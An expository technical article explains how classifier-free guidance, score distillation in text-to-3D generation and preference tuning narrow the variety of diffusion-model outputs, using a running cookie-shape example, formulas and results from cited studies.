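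For the two cookie shapes, the tilted distribution is still a good approximation. Solving the sampling equation numerically for a sampler that adds no fresh noise also gives 98–99% round cookies. With more alternatives, their relative positions affect the result. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, placed ten possible outputs evenly around a circle and let the prompt double the probability of four neighbouring ones. The tilted distribution keeps those four equally common at any guidance strength. In 200,000 simulated samples, however, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most common one at strength 3, and only 10% as often at strength 9. The two outer points of the group nearly vanished. Guidance can therefore create a default among alternatives that the prompt favours equally.

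Jiang and Ma derive an exact correction to the tilted distribution for samplers that add no fresh noise. The correction multiplies the distribution by a penalty that grows along a sampling path wherever the predictions with and without the prompt disagree. Stronger guidance increases the penalty.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* that, for mixtures of bell curves, guidance makes samples easier to assign to their class and reduces the entropy of the output. Their proof treats each class as a single bell curve, so it covers narrowing within one type of output but not the loss of an entire type from a class.

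### Three stages of narrowing

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) analyse a prompt with several modes, which is closer to the cookie case. They model the pictures that fit the prompt as a mixture of bell curves and the pictures without a prompt as one broad bell curve. In this model, guidance acts in three stages.

While the noise is strong, guidance magnifies a prediction that is still close to an average. For the 80/20 cookies, that prediction is about 0.6 with the prompt. Without the prompt it is about 0, assuming the two shapes are equally common in that case. At *g* = 3 the guided prediction is 1.8, well past 1, the value for a round cookie, so almost every path starts moving towards round. The overshoot also inflates the values in the picture, which Jin and colleagues link to oversaturated colours.

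As the noise falls, the modes separate and each path settles on one of them. Guidance adds little bias at this stage. Jin and colleagues prove for two modes that part of the region leading to the weaker mode stays the same at any guidance strength. The weaker mode disappears from the output because the early pull of guidance has left few paths in that region.

Near the end of sampling, each path is close to one mode, and guidance pulls it more strongly towards that mode's centre. Two round cookies that would have differed in their crumbs and cracks therefore come out more alike.

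Jin and colleagues tested the first effect by changing when guidance was strong. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance, whether throughout or only at the start, produced mostly cool-toned rooms with large windows. Weak guidance at the start gave more varied layouts and colours. To test the last effect, they generated a picture of a futuristic city halfway from one starting noise, added small disturbances and continued. With strong late guidance, the flying cars were nearly identical and the finished pictures differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 when guidance stayed weak. Each test used a single prompt chosen as an illustration, but the results fit the evidence that layout settles early and detail late.

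### Concentration around the zero-noise image

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact formula for the guided distribution under similar assumptions. They assume that the pictures that fit the prompt form several bell-shaped clusters, all equally far from a common centre, and that the distribution without a prompt is a single bell curve at that centre. Networks produce much worse pictures without a prompt than with one, so they deliberately treat the no-prompt prediction as a crude summary of the data.

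The formula is a product of two parts:

*p*_g(*x*) = *W*(*x*) × *M*(*x*)

*M* is a magnified copy of the clusters. Each one lies *g* times as far from the centre as before, and its variance is *g* times as large. This exaggerates whatever sets a cluster apart. The weight *W* depends on the starting noise *z* that leads to picture *x*:

*W*(*x*) = *g*^(*n*/2) exp[−(*g* − 1)|*z*|² / (2*g*)]

Here *n* is the number of values in the picture, and |*z*| is the size of the noise relative to the spread of a cluster. The weight is greatest when *z* is zero, so guided samples concentrate around the picture generated from zero starting noise.

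Their one-dimensional example uses two equal peaks at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and a single bell curve at 0 for the distribution without a prompt. The formula gives these positions for the right-hand peak:

| Guidance strength | Centre after magnification alone | Median of the guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 27.0 |
| 20 | 60 | 54.7 |

The samples move far out, but the weight pulls them back towards the zero-noise point, here 0, and limits their spread. At *g* = 3, magnification alone would make each peak 1.7 times as wide, but the range that holds the middle 80% of its samples becomes only 1.3 times as wide. Both peaks keep their share of the samples because they are mirror images around the zero-noise point. With unequal peaks, the shares can shift. In the 80/20 cookie example, zero noise leads to a round cookie, so the pull shifts the balance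 towards round ones.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that however strong the guidance is, the weighting curve is never narrower than the original cluster, so the outputs do not concentrate on a single picture.

The researchers tested these predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2-klein, and models they had trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 samples per prompt or class at each guidance strength. Stronger guidance moved the clusters along the predicted directions but had no net effect along random ones. Samples within a cluster leaned inwards, as the formula predicts.

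In a further test on FLUX.2-klein, researchers examined which of two plausible outcomes prevailed for each prompt, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. A blank start was unlike anything in the model's training and often produced flat or striped images, so the researchers removed only the coarse structure of the noise. This tended to give a standard, centred composition. They then generated images from the same 512 noise patterns at guidance strengths from 1 to 12 and used a vision-language model to label the results.

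When a prompt's outputs split almost evenly between two alternatives without guidance, the alternative shown in the zero-noise picture became more common as guidance strength rose, but the other still appeared at high strengths. The main chart contains only the five prompts with the largest increases, so it is weak evidence of the average effect. The theory also assumes that the distribution without a prompt has the same spread as each cluster. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since that distribution should be much wider.

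### How much variety guidance costs

Developers accept some narrowing because the gain in quality is large. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, whose FID improved from 9.62 to 2.27 with guidance of 1.5. FID measures how far a collection of generated pictures is from a collection of real ones, so lower is better. It penalises both poor pictures and missing variety.

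Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. One of their measures was the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the subject of each picture confidently and the whole set covers many subjects. The score hardly changes if all the pictures of one subject, such as dogs, look alike.

| Guidance strength | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
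|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. With more guidance, individual pictures become easier to recognise, but the set as a whole resembles the real set less. At *g* = 2 the FID is already slightly worse than with no guidance. This is partly because the pictures are less varied and partly because strong guidance oversaturates their colours.

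Jiang and Ma generated 16 pictures for each of 100 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the variety within each prompt using the Vendi score, the effective number of different pictures. The score fell from 6.54 at guidance strength 3 to 5.40 at 7 and 5.18 at 11. It rose to 5.67 at 23, but only because the pictures were breaking up into artefacts. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports a similar fall in variety for Stable Diffusion 1.4 between strengths 3.5 and 7.5.

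Over the same range, the pictures matched their prompts better. Their CLIP score rose from 30.15 at strength 3 to 31.29 at strength 7, higher than the 30.57 that real photographs scored with their own captions. This is to be expected, because guidance favours pictures for which the prompt is a likely caption. Jiang and Ma used only eight denoising steps, which lowers quality, so the exact figures may not apply to normal use. Text-to-3D methods often set the strength much higher.

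### Changing the guidance rule

Since the early pull and the late contraction both reduce variety, an obvious remedy is to apply guidance only between them. In *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025) compared this method with constant guidance on two ImageNet models. For the larger model, they applied guidance only at noise levels between 0.19 and 1.61, in runs that started at 80. Recall, the share of the real pictures' variety that the output covers, rose from 0.65 to 0.68, and FID improved from 1.81 to 1.50. For the smaller model, recall rose from 0.57 to 0.61.

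Results for text-to-image models are less consistent. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 at strength 7, Jiang and Ma found that limiting guidance to an interval raised the Vendi score from 5.40 to 5.95 but lowered the predicted human rating. Their own smoother schedule, also strongest in the middle, reached 5.71 with almost no loss in rating. In their ten-point example at strength 9, a simpler version of this schedule made the rarest of the four favoured points appear 81% as often as the most common one, instead of 10%. But *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) found that with FLUX.1 [dev], limited-interval guidance produced sets no more varied than ordinary independent draws.

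The number of steps also affects diversity. Jin and colleagues tested a guidance schedule that rises and then falls, at a nominal strength of 9. With 10 runs of the network per picture, the schedule raised their diversity score from 1.08 under constant guidance to 1.22. With 20 runs, constant guidance scored 1.20 and the schedule 1.23, so much of the diversity the schedule recovered at 10 runs had been lost because the steps were coarse.

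Moufad and colleagues describe another remedy, from earlier work, that replaces the unprompted prediction with that of a smaller or less trained model given the same prompt. Guidance then exaggerates the difference between the better model and the weaker one. Under the tilted distribution, if both models draw 80% round cookies, the share stays at 80%, while faults more common in the weaker model, such as blur, become rarer. This depends on the weaker model having the same proportions as the main one. If it draws only 70% round cookies, guidance of 3 raises the share to 92%.

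Moufad and colleagues also found that the guidance formula lacks a term needed to sample the tilted distribution. This term pushes each step towards noisy pictures for which the predictions with and without the prompt differ most. They call it a repulsive force because it counteracts the crowding of samples. In their one-dimensional example, guided paths without it collapsed onto a single peak and neglected other regions with substantial probability. The term fades as the noise falls, so ordinary guidance is nearly correct late in the run.

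The term is hard to compute, and their sampler avoids it. It first draws a complete picture with little or no guidance, which settles the layout. Then it twice adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with guidance. On the larger ImageNet model, recall was 0.68 and FID 1.48, about the same as with a limited interval. Even a perfect correction would only make the sampler reach the tilted distribution, which lacks the full range of the data. In that distribution, 98.5% of the cookies are round when the prompt favours that shape.

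### Guidance and the variety of early models

In the GRADE study, early versions of Stable Diffusion roughly matched the attribute variety of their training pictures, even though people normally run the model with guidance. This limits how much guidance can explain. If guidance had changed every attribute as much as the formula changes the share in the invented banana example, from 94.6% to 98.5%, normalised entropy would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.11, a drop of 0.19 compared with the 0.02 measured for Stable Diffusion 1.1.

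One possible reason is that many attributes are about as common with the prompt as without it, like the cookies in the second row of the first table. Another is that the no-prompt prediction may be too crude to capture the right proportions of yellow and green bananas, in which case the tilted distribution would not reliably predict what happens to colour.

GRADE counts listed attributes such as shape and material, whereas the Vendi score depends on the pictures' overall look. A set of cookie pictures can keep its mix of shapes while the camera angle, lighting and background become more alike. The stage-wise analysis predicts losses in layout and fine detail. Guidance is therefore a better explanation for pictures looking alike than for cookies being round in these early models.

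Guidance can strengthen a particular skew, as Roos and colleagues found for the share of men among generated lawyers. The cleanest way to measure its effect is to change only the guidance strength, keeping the model, prompt and starting noise fixed, and count how often each attribute appears. Pfrommer and colleagues did this with FLUX.2-klein, but only for prompts where the less common alternative made up at least 15% of the unguided pictures. That threshold would have excluded a skew as strong as 98% of cookies being round.

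## Score distillation in text-to-3D generation

Score distillation builds a 3D object using an image model trained only on flat pictures. A program starts with a shapeless object and adjusts it until pictures of it from all sides are likely under the image model. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which needed no 3D training data, because captioned 3D objects were much scarcer than captioned pictures. The resulting objects often had oversaturated colours and overly smooth surfaces, and different random seeds gave nearly the same object.

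### One step of the optimisation

DreamFusion stores the object in a small neural network that gives the colour and density at any point in space. At each step, it places a camera and a light at random and renders a 64-by-64-pixel picture. It adds a random amount of noise and passes the noisy picture and the prompt to Google's image model Imagen, which estimates the noise. DreamFusion then subtracts the noise it added from this estimate. The difference indicates how the pixels should change to make the picture more likely, and DreamFusion adjusts the object accordingly. It repeats this 15,000 times, which takes about an hour and a half on a machine with four specialised chips.

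In symbols, the gradient is

E[*w*(*t*) (ε̂ − ε) ∂*x*/∂θ].

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the image model's estimate of it, and *x* is the rendered picture. θ is the set of numbers that define the object, so ∂*x*/∂θ describes how the picture changes when the object does. The weight *w*(*t*) depends on the noise level *t*, and E is the average over noise, noise levels and cameras.

An exact derivative of the usual training error would have one more factor, which describes how the network's estimate changes with its input. Poole and colleagues left it out because it was expensive to compute and unreliable at low noise. They then showed that the shorter formula is the gradient of a different loss:

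E[(σₜ/αₜ) *w*(*t*) *D*(*q*(*x*ₜ | θ, camera) ‖ *p*(*x*ₜ | prompt))].

Here *q* is the distribution of noisy versions *x*ₜ of the rendered picture, and *p* is the image model's distribution of noisy pictures for the prompt. The factors αₜ and σₜ scale the picture and the noise. Because *q* comes first, this is reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. Poole and colleagues suggested that mode-seeking might be why different seeds gave such similar objects.

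### The missing reward for variety

Reverse KL has two parts:

*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = −E[ln *p*] − *H*(*q*),

where E averages over *q*, and *H*(*q*) is the entropy of *q*. The first part favours likely outputs, and the second rewards variety. For a generator that draws 80% round and 20% square cookies, like its data, the parts are 0.50 and 0.50, so the divergence is 0. For one that draws only round cookies, they are 0.22 and 0, so the divergence is 0.22. With the entropy term, the varied generator is better. Without it, the comparison is 0.50 against 0.22, and the generator that draws only round cookies wins.

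Score distillation loses the entropy term because it optimises one object at a time. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*, point out that the noisy renderings of one object from one camera form a bell curve whose width depends only on the noise level. Changing the object moves the curve but can't widen it, so its entropy is constant. The optimisation therefore only makes each view as likely as possible, independently of the others.

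The usual explanation, that reverse KL is mode-seeking, therefore omits the important condition that score distillation optimizes a single object. Unlike a flexible generator, a single object can't reproduce all the data, and its loss doesn't reward differences from the objects that other seeds produce.

### A cookie under score distillation

The one-number cookie example, in which 80% of cookies are round (+1) and 20% are square (−1), also shows how blur can arise. Ordinary sampling steadily lowers the noise, but score distillation keeps returning to strong noise, where the image model's predictions are close to an average. The object stops changing when its current value equals the model's prediction of the clean picture, averaged over fresh noise.

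With exact predictions and no guidance, that point is 0.61 if the noise level is fixed at 2, about 0.7 at 1, and 0.96 at 0.5. At strong noise, the cookie ends as a blend close to the mean of 0.6. At each of these levels, even an object that starts square drifts to the round side, so different starting points lead to the same slightly blurred cookie, although the data contain two sharp shapes.

Guidance moves the resting point. If the two shapes are equally common without a prompt, a cookie at a noise level of 2 settles at these values:

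| Guidance strength | Resting value (round = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.1 |

DreamFusion used a guidance strength of about 100 because weaker guidance gave overly smooth results. In the example, guidance that strong removes the blend but pushes the value far beyond anything in the data. In a real picture, where each colour value has an upper limit, this could produce extreme colours.

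### Competing explanations of smoothness and saturation

In *VividDreamer*, Zhuo, Ma and colleagues (2024) attribute the two faults to different parts of the gradient. They split ε̂ − ε into a reconstruction term (the unguided estimate minus the added noise) and a guidance term (the estimate with the prompt minus the estimate without it). They then used each term alone to generate 2D images of an astronaut riding a horse. The guidance term produced images that matched the prompt but had distorted shapes and severe oversaturation, even when starting from a good image. The reconstruction term produced no recognisable image from noise, and it degraded a good image into meaningless noise.

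When they used both terms, raising the guidance strength increased detail and saturation together, and lowering it made the picture smoother. They attribute the smoothness to the error in reconstructing a picture from strong noise in a single step. This fits the cookie example, where the single-step prediction is an average. Their evidence is mainly pictures for one prompt, and a term that fails alone may behave differently in combination. Still, it suggests that developers had to choose between too much smoothness and too much saturation, and that strong guidance led to the latter.

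Their remedy replaces the reconstruction term with the difference between the model's predictions at two neighbouring noise levels. It works at a guidance strength of 7.5, which is normal for 2D images, and produces objects with more detail and less saturated colours.

In *PlacidDreamer*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also blame guidance for saturation, but think the main problem is its fixed strength. They divide the gradient into prompt guidance and a second part, which they call smoothing guidance. In more than 30% of cases, the two pointed partly against each other, so a step dominated by the prompt undid some of the smoothing. Over thousands of steps, these conflicts can add up to unnatural colours. Optimisation also has no obvious stopping point, so it often continues past the object's best state. Their method chooses each step so that it never works against either part of the gradient.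 Adding it to several existing 3D systems, with nothing else changed, improved the results. This supports their explanation, though the method could help for other reasons.

Both faults also appear in 2D. In *ProlificDreamer*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used score distillation to optimise the pixels of a flat picture directly, without a camera. The results again had saturated colours and smooth surfaces at a guidance strength of 100, and the method also failed at low strengths. Ordinary sampling from the same image model produced realistic pictures, so the optimisation method must cause much of the problem.

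Low resolution also contributes to the lack of fine detail in 3D. Poole and colleagues attributed the problem partly to their 64-pixel pictures. When Wang, Lu and colleagues rendered an elephant skull at a higher resolution, its surface became more detailed before they changed the loss. Limiting the later steps to weaker noise added further detail. The cookie example predicts this second gain, because its resting point moves from 0.61 to 0.96 as the noise level falls from 2 to 0.5.

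### Whether score distillation finds modes at all

In two-dimensional tests by Thamizharasan and colleagues, score distillation often missed the peaks of the data, where a purely mode-seeking method would settle. It sometimes settled well outside the data, at points they call "phantom modes". The cookie that rests at 0.61 is a simple example of this.

They compared score distillation with ordinary sampling and with their own method, mean-shift distillation. At each step, their method draws a sample near the current point and moves towards it. As the neighbourhood shrinks, these steps lead to the true peaks. The table gives precision (the share of outputs that fall where there are data), then recall (how much of the data's variety the outputs cover). These results use the exact formula for the predictions, so errors in a trained network can't explain them.

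| Test pattern | Ordinary sampling | Score distillation | Mean-shift distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.33 |
| Spiral | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.18 |
| Pinwheel | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.03 | 0.99 / 0.01 |

A method that finds peaks has high precision and low recall, so its outputs are realistic but narrow. Score distillation had low recall on all three patterns and very low precision on two of them. Mode-seeking can explain why its outputs are alike, but not why so many miss the data. The tests used points on a plane, so the size of the error may differ for pictures, which have far more dimensions. The researchers suspect the same bias causes blur in real pictures.

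### Making objects differ from one another

Wang, Lu and colleagues tried to restore variety by optimising several objects together. Their method, variational score distillation, treats the objects as samples from a distribution of possible scenes. A second network, a lightly retrained copy of the image model, learns to denoise renderings of the current objects. The program then replaces the added noise ε in the gradient with this second network's estimate:

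E[*w*(*t*) (ε̂ − ε̂₂) ∂*x*/∂θ].

The first estimate pulls renderings towards likely pictures. Subtracting the second pushes them away from what the current objects have in common. The loss is still reverse KL, but *q* now covers several objects and can widen. In theory, with enough objects and exact predictions, the method reproduces the image model's full distribution.

*ProlificDreamer* optimised at most four objects at a time because of limited computing power, and used a single object for most comparisons. With a single object, the entropy is constant again. A perfect second network could then infer the clean rendering from the camera position and recover the added noise exactly, making the new gradient identical to the old one. The paper's sharper single objects must therefore come from differences between the second network's estimate and the added noise, or from changes such as higher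 resolution and weaker guidance. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that the learned network generalises better than the fixed noise. It also lets them use a guidance strength of 7.5, and they found that weaker guidance gives more varied objects.

Xu, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Score Distillation*, changed the noise instead. Score distillation draws fresh noise at every step, so no single draw shapes the result as the starting noise does in ordinary sampling. They gave each object one starting noise and made its optimisation follow the path a sampler would take from that noise. They generated ten objects for each of 15 prompts and measured how different the objects looked from the same camera. They also used FID to measure how closely the renderings resembled pictures from the image model.

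| Method | Visual difference (higher is more varied) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Score distillation via inversion | 0.241 | 248.0 |
| Original score distillation | 0.270 | 270.8 |
| Variational score distillation | 0.334 | 269.2 |
| Diverse score distillation, with fresh noise | 0.333 | 265.8 |
| Diverse score distillation | 0.401 | 251.4 |

Score distillation via inversion works backwards from the current rendering to the noise that would have produced it. It had the best FID in this comparison but the least variety, so fixing the blur does not make objects more varied. The last two rows isolate the effect of the noise: returning to fresh noise lowered the difference score from 0.401 to 0.333, which suggests that the original method discards much of the variety a seed could provide.

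The difference score would count two copies of the same object as different if they faced different directions, and visual faults can also raise it. However, FID improved at the same time, so faults probably do not explain most of the gain.

Do and Hua blame reverse KL for saturation, smoothness and lack of variety, and propose replacing it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically and can't become infinite. They can't compute this divergence directly, so they approximate its gradient by comparing the image model's predictions for the current rendering and for a deliberately less typical version of it. They also use a guidance strength of 13.5, far below DreamFusion's, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the divergence.

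The evidence on variety is also mixed. Their objects scored higher than those from an earlier method, DiverseDream, on a measure of how many different categories a classifier assigns to the renderings (5.68 against 2.63). But they were slightly more alike on a second measure, which compares visual features (average similarity of 0.668 against 0.644).

These results suggest that the three faults have separate causes. Repeated strong noise can blur an object, strong guidance can oversaturate it, and optimising one object with fresh noise can erase the differences between seeds. Reverse KL plausibly explains part of the similarity between objects, but it doesn't explain all three faults well.

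### Faces on several sides

An object made by score distillation may have a face on its front and another on its back. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces. It's easy to miss in a single picture, because each view looks plausible.

Poole and colleagues expected a prompt such as "a bulldog" to describe a front view better than a back view. Their program therefore adds "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on the camera's position. Without these phrases, a bulldog in a pirate hat came out with several faces. The phrases helped, but later studies still found many extra faces.

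Image models often don't follow viewpoint phrases such as "back view". In *RecDreamer*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) classified generated pictures by viewpoint and found that front views dominated overall, even when prompts named another direction. This is an override, although the program, not the user, wrote the phrase.

When a model's default view partly overrides the prompt, optimisation can make the override complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of pictures for "a bulldog" show the face and the rest show the back, and that adding "back view" multiplies the odds of a back view by five. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, so 36% of samples would show the back. A user who generated several pictures would probably get a back view. An optimiser that always moved towards the more likely alternative would put a face on the back of every bulldog. The front and back of an object share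 no surface, so the front view would not contradict the second face.

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe this as mode collapse across the views of one object. Variational score distillation doesn't prevent it, because its second network receives the camera position and handles each view separately. Their alternative, entropic score distillation, also uses a version of the second network's estimate without the camera position. The gradient becomes

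E[*w*(*t*) (ε̂ − λε̂ₐ − (1 − λ)ε̂_b) ∂*x*/∂θ],

where ε̂ₐ is the estimate without the camera position and ε̂_b the estimate with it. This adds a reward for the entropy of all the views taken together, which is low if every side shows the same face. At λ = 0, the method is the same as variational score distillation. At λ = 1, the extra faces disappeared in an example of a dog statue, but so did some realistic texture. A value of about 0.5 worked best.

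Human judges assessed objects for 120 prompts and counted 18 successes for the original method (15%), 23 for variational score distillation (19%) and 67 for entropic score distillation (56%). The large gain supports the idea that treating views separately contributes to the problem, although 44% of the objects made with entropic score distillation still failed. These success rates don't measure variety between objects, because a generator could produce the same correctly shaped bulldog every time.

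Zheng and colleagues changed the image model's view bias directly. Their method multiplies the probability of each picture by

Σ [*f*(*c*) / *p*(*c*)] *p*(*c* | *x*),

where *c* is a view category such as front or back, *p*(*c*) its share in the image model's output, *f*(*c*) the desired share, and *p*(*c* | *x*) the probability that picture *x* belongs to that category. If 70% of pictures showed the front and 10% each of the other three sides, an equal split would multiply front views by 0.36 and the others by 2.5. Reweighting can't create a view that the image model never draws, so the researchers also add phrases such as "from back view" to the prompt. In their examples, the method reduced repeated faces while keeping texture quality close to that of variational score distillation. This is fairly direct evidence that view bias contributes to the Janus problem.

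Automatic measures of the problem give inconsistent results. Zheng and colleagues rendered objects for 22 prompts and measured how evenly a classifier spread them over the view categories. Their method scored 1.249, the original score distillation 1.154, entropic score distillation 1.093 and the variational method 1.068. The original method ranked above the entropic one, although the entropic one had done far better with human judges. A vague object can score high because the classifier cannot clearly identify which side is shown. Zheng and colleagues' method also used this classifier during optimisation, which gives it an advantage.

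Wang, Xu and colleagues had a similar problem. Only 15% of the original method's objects succeeded, yet it scored highest on their measure of variety between views, at 4.86 compared with 4.03 for the entropic method. They therefore also measured how confidently the classifier labelled each view.

Measures of how well renderings match the prompt can give higher scores to objects with extra faces. In DreamFusion's tests, the version that gave the bulldog several heads had the highest match score on unlit colour renderings. Zheng and colleagues' objects scored slightly worse than those made with variational score distillation, and they attribute this to their objects' correct back views, which match the prompt less well. A person inspecting an object from several sides can detect this fault more reliably than an automatic score.

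An image model that receives the camera position, like MVDream, can reduce the need for phrases such as "back view". MVDream was trained on several views of the same objects. Xu and colleagues' method still produced extra faces with Stable Diffusion, but in the examples shown with MVDream, it produced varied objects without extra faces. With the original score distillation, MVDream's objects lacked variety, so the camera position helps to give an object one face but doesn't make different seeds produce different objects.

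### Generators trained on 3D assets

Many newer generators learn from 3D objects and don't need score distillation. Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0, released in January 2025, uses a common design. One network compresses each training object into a set of numbers that describes its shape. Given a picture of the object, a flow model learns to turn random noise into such a set. A decoder converts that set into a surface, and a separate image model paints the surface from several sides. Microsoft's TRELLIS also uses flow models on compressed objects, but it first generates a rough layout of the occupied space and then fills in local shape and appearance. It can start from text or a picture.

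These systems generate the whole shape together, so they should be less likely to put a second face on the back. The objects they are trained on normally have one face, and no separate optimisation pushes each view to look like the front. Zhuo and colleagues noted in 2024 that such generators were fast and consistent from all sides, but that scarce 3D data limited their quality and variety. That remark predates the systems of 2025 and 2026 and doesn't include a count of default outputs.

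A single picture doesn't fully determine the shape of an object's hidden sides. A photograph of a mug, for example, may not show whether there is a handle at the back. Xu and colleagues tested score distillation with an image model that predicts new views from one picture. The usual method gave much the same hidden geometry each time, whereas theirs gave several plausible versions from the same image model. These were selected examples, and the objects still came from optimisation rather than from a generator trained on 3D shapes.

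No one seems to have measured well what directly trained generators supply by default for unseen sides, proportions or atypical shapes. T3Bench, a common test with 300 prompts, scores the quality of objects and how well they match the prompt, but not how often a given shape appears. So it is unknown whether these systems reproduce the mix of shapes in their training assets or narrow it further.

A useful test would be to generate a hundred objects from one picture of a mug with no visible handle and count how many have a handle at the back. Comparing that share with the share among training mugs that look the same from the front would distinguish the effect of a skewed dataset from mode collapse. Testing whether the default overrides the prompt would require a prompt that specifies a mug without a handle.

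For text prompts, a test would also have to separate the image model's effect from the 3D generator's, because some systems first turn the text into a picture and then build the object from it. PlacidDreamer, which combines this approach with score distillation, starts with a picture from Stable Diffusion or MVDream. If that picture shows a round cookie, the 3D stage receives the round shape as input and has to determine only the cookie's thickness and underside.

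## Preference tuning, fast models and the polished look

The image model that supplies a 3D system with its picture of a cookie has often had extra training to make its pictures more appealing. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that most models on the open-weight leaderboard of LMArena, a site where people vote between pairs of pictures, have had this preference tuning. Developers also distil many models into fast versions that need only about four denoising steps. Either stage can narrow the range of outputs and make them look more polished.

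### From choices to scores

Preference tuning starts with people comparing pictures. For Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection of such comparisons, users saw two pictures and clicked the one they preferred. Other teams had people rank four pictures at a time. A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It takes a picture and its prompt and returns one number, *r*.

The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose picture A over picture B is

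*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(B) − *r*(A)]).

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If 80% of raters pick a round cookie over a square one, the odds are 4 to 1 and the scores should differ by ln 4, or 1.39. The gap depends on how many raters agree, not on how strongly they feel. If 99% of them find a glossy cookie very slightly nicer than a matt one, the gap is ln 99, or 4.6, far larger than the gap for a shape that divides raters but that both sides feel strongly about.

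Some developers discard image pairs that raters disagree on before training. Raters for HPSv3, a widely used reward model, first had to match the judgement of professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers then kept only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that unconventional tastes would show up mainly in the disagreements.

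### Why a small lead in reward becomes a large lead in probability

Let *p* be the generator's distribution before tuning and *q* its distribution afterwards. If the goal is only to maximise the average reward, Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*), the best *q* puts all its probability on the highest-scoring picture, however small that picture's lead. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

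Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − *b* *D*(*q* ‖ *p*),

where *D* is the reverse KL divergence and *b* sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out *D* and combining the two sums gives

−*b* Σ *q*(*x*) ln { *q*(*x*) / [*p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*)] }.

Apart from a constant, this is −*b* times the divergence between *q* and the distribution proportional to *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*). The total is highest when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible result of tuning is

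*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*).

If a model can produce only two pictures, tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(gap/*b*), where gap is the difference in their scores. The table shows the probability of a glossy picture that scores 0.1 higher than a plain one.

| *b* | Glossy picture, if 50% before tuning | Glossy picture, if 20% before tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 21.6% |
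| 0.1 | 73.1% | 40.5% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 64.9% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The second column of results shows that tuning can replace a default as well as strengthen one. The plain picture made up 80% of the output before tuning. It never disappears, but at *b* = 0.02 a user would need about 38 draws on average to see it.

The penalty does little to prevent this kind of loss because it is a reverse KL divergence. Dropping half of all outputs adds only 0.69*b* to the penalty, so at *b* = 0.02 an increase of 0.014 in average reward is enough to offset it. The effect of *b* also depends on the scale of the reward scores. HPSv3 scores run from roughly 0 to 15, whereas scores from its predecessor HPSv2.1 lie around 0.3. Developers choose *b* by trial and error, stop training early, or combine several reward models.

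### Whether raters favour the familiar as such

Reweighting narrows the output even if the raters have no special liking for typical pictures. If they do, the narrowing is worse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, make this argument for language models. They propose that raters systematically favour familiar text, partly because people find it easier to process, and call this typicality bias. They write the reward as

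*r*(*x*) = *r*_true(*x*) + α ln *p*(*x*),

leaving out a noise term, where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness and α the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for *q* gives

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)^(1 + α/*b*) exp(*r*_true(*x*)/*b*).

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor drops out and tuning raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1. If α equals *b*, the power is 2, and an 80/20 split between round and square cookies becomes 94/6. Typicality bias, unlike guidance, sharpens the split even if the prompt doesn't change the odds.

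To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer that an untuned language model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the measured bias could be raters' preference for clear writing.

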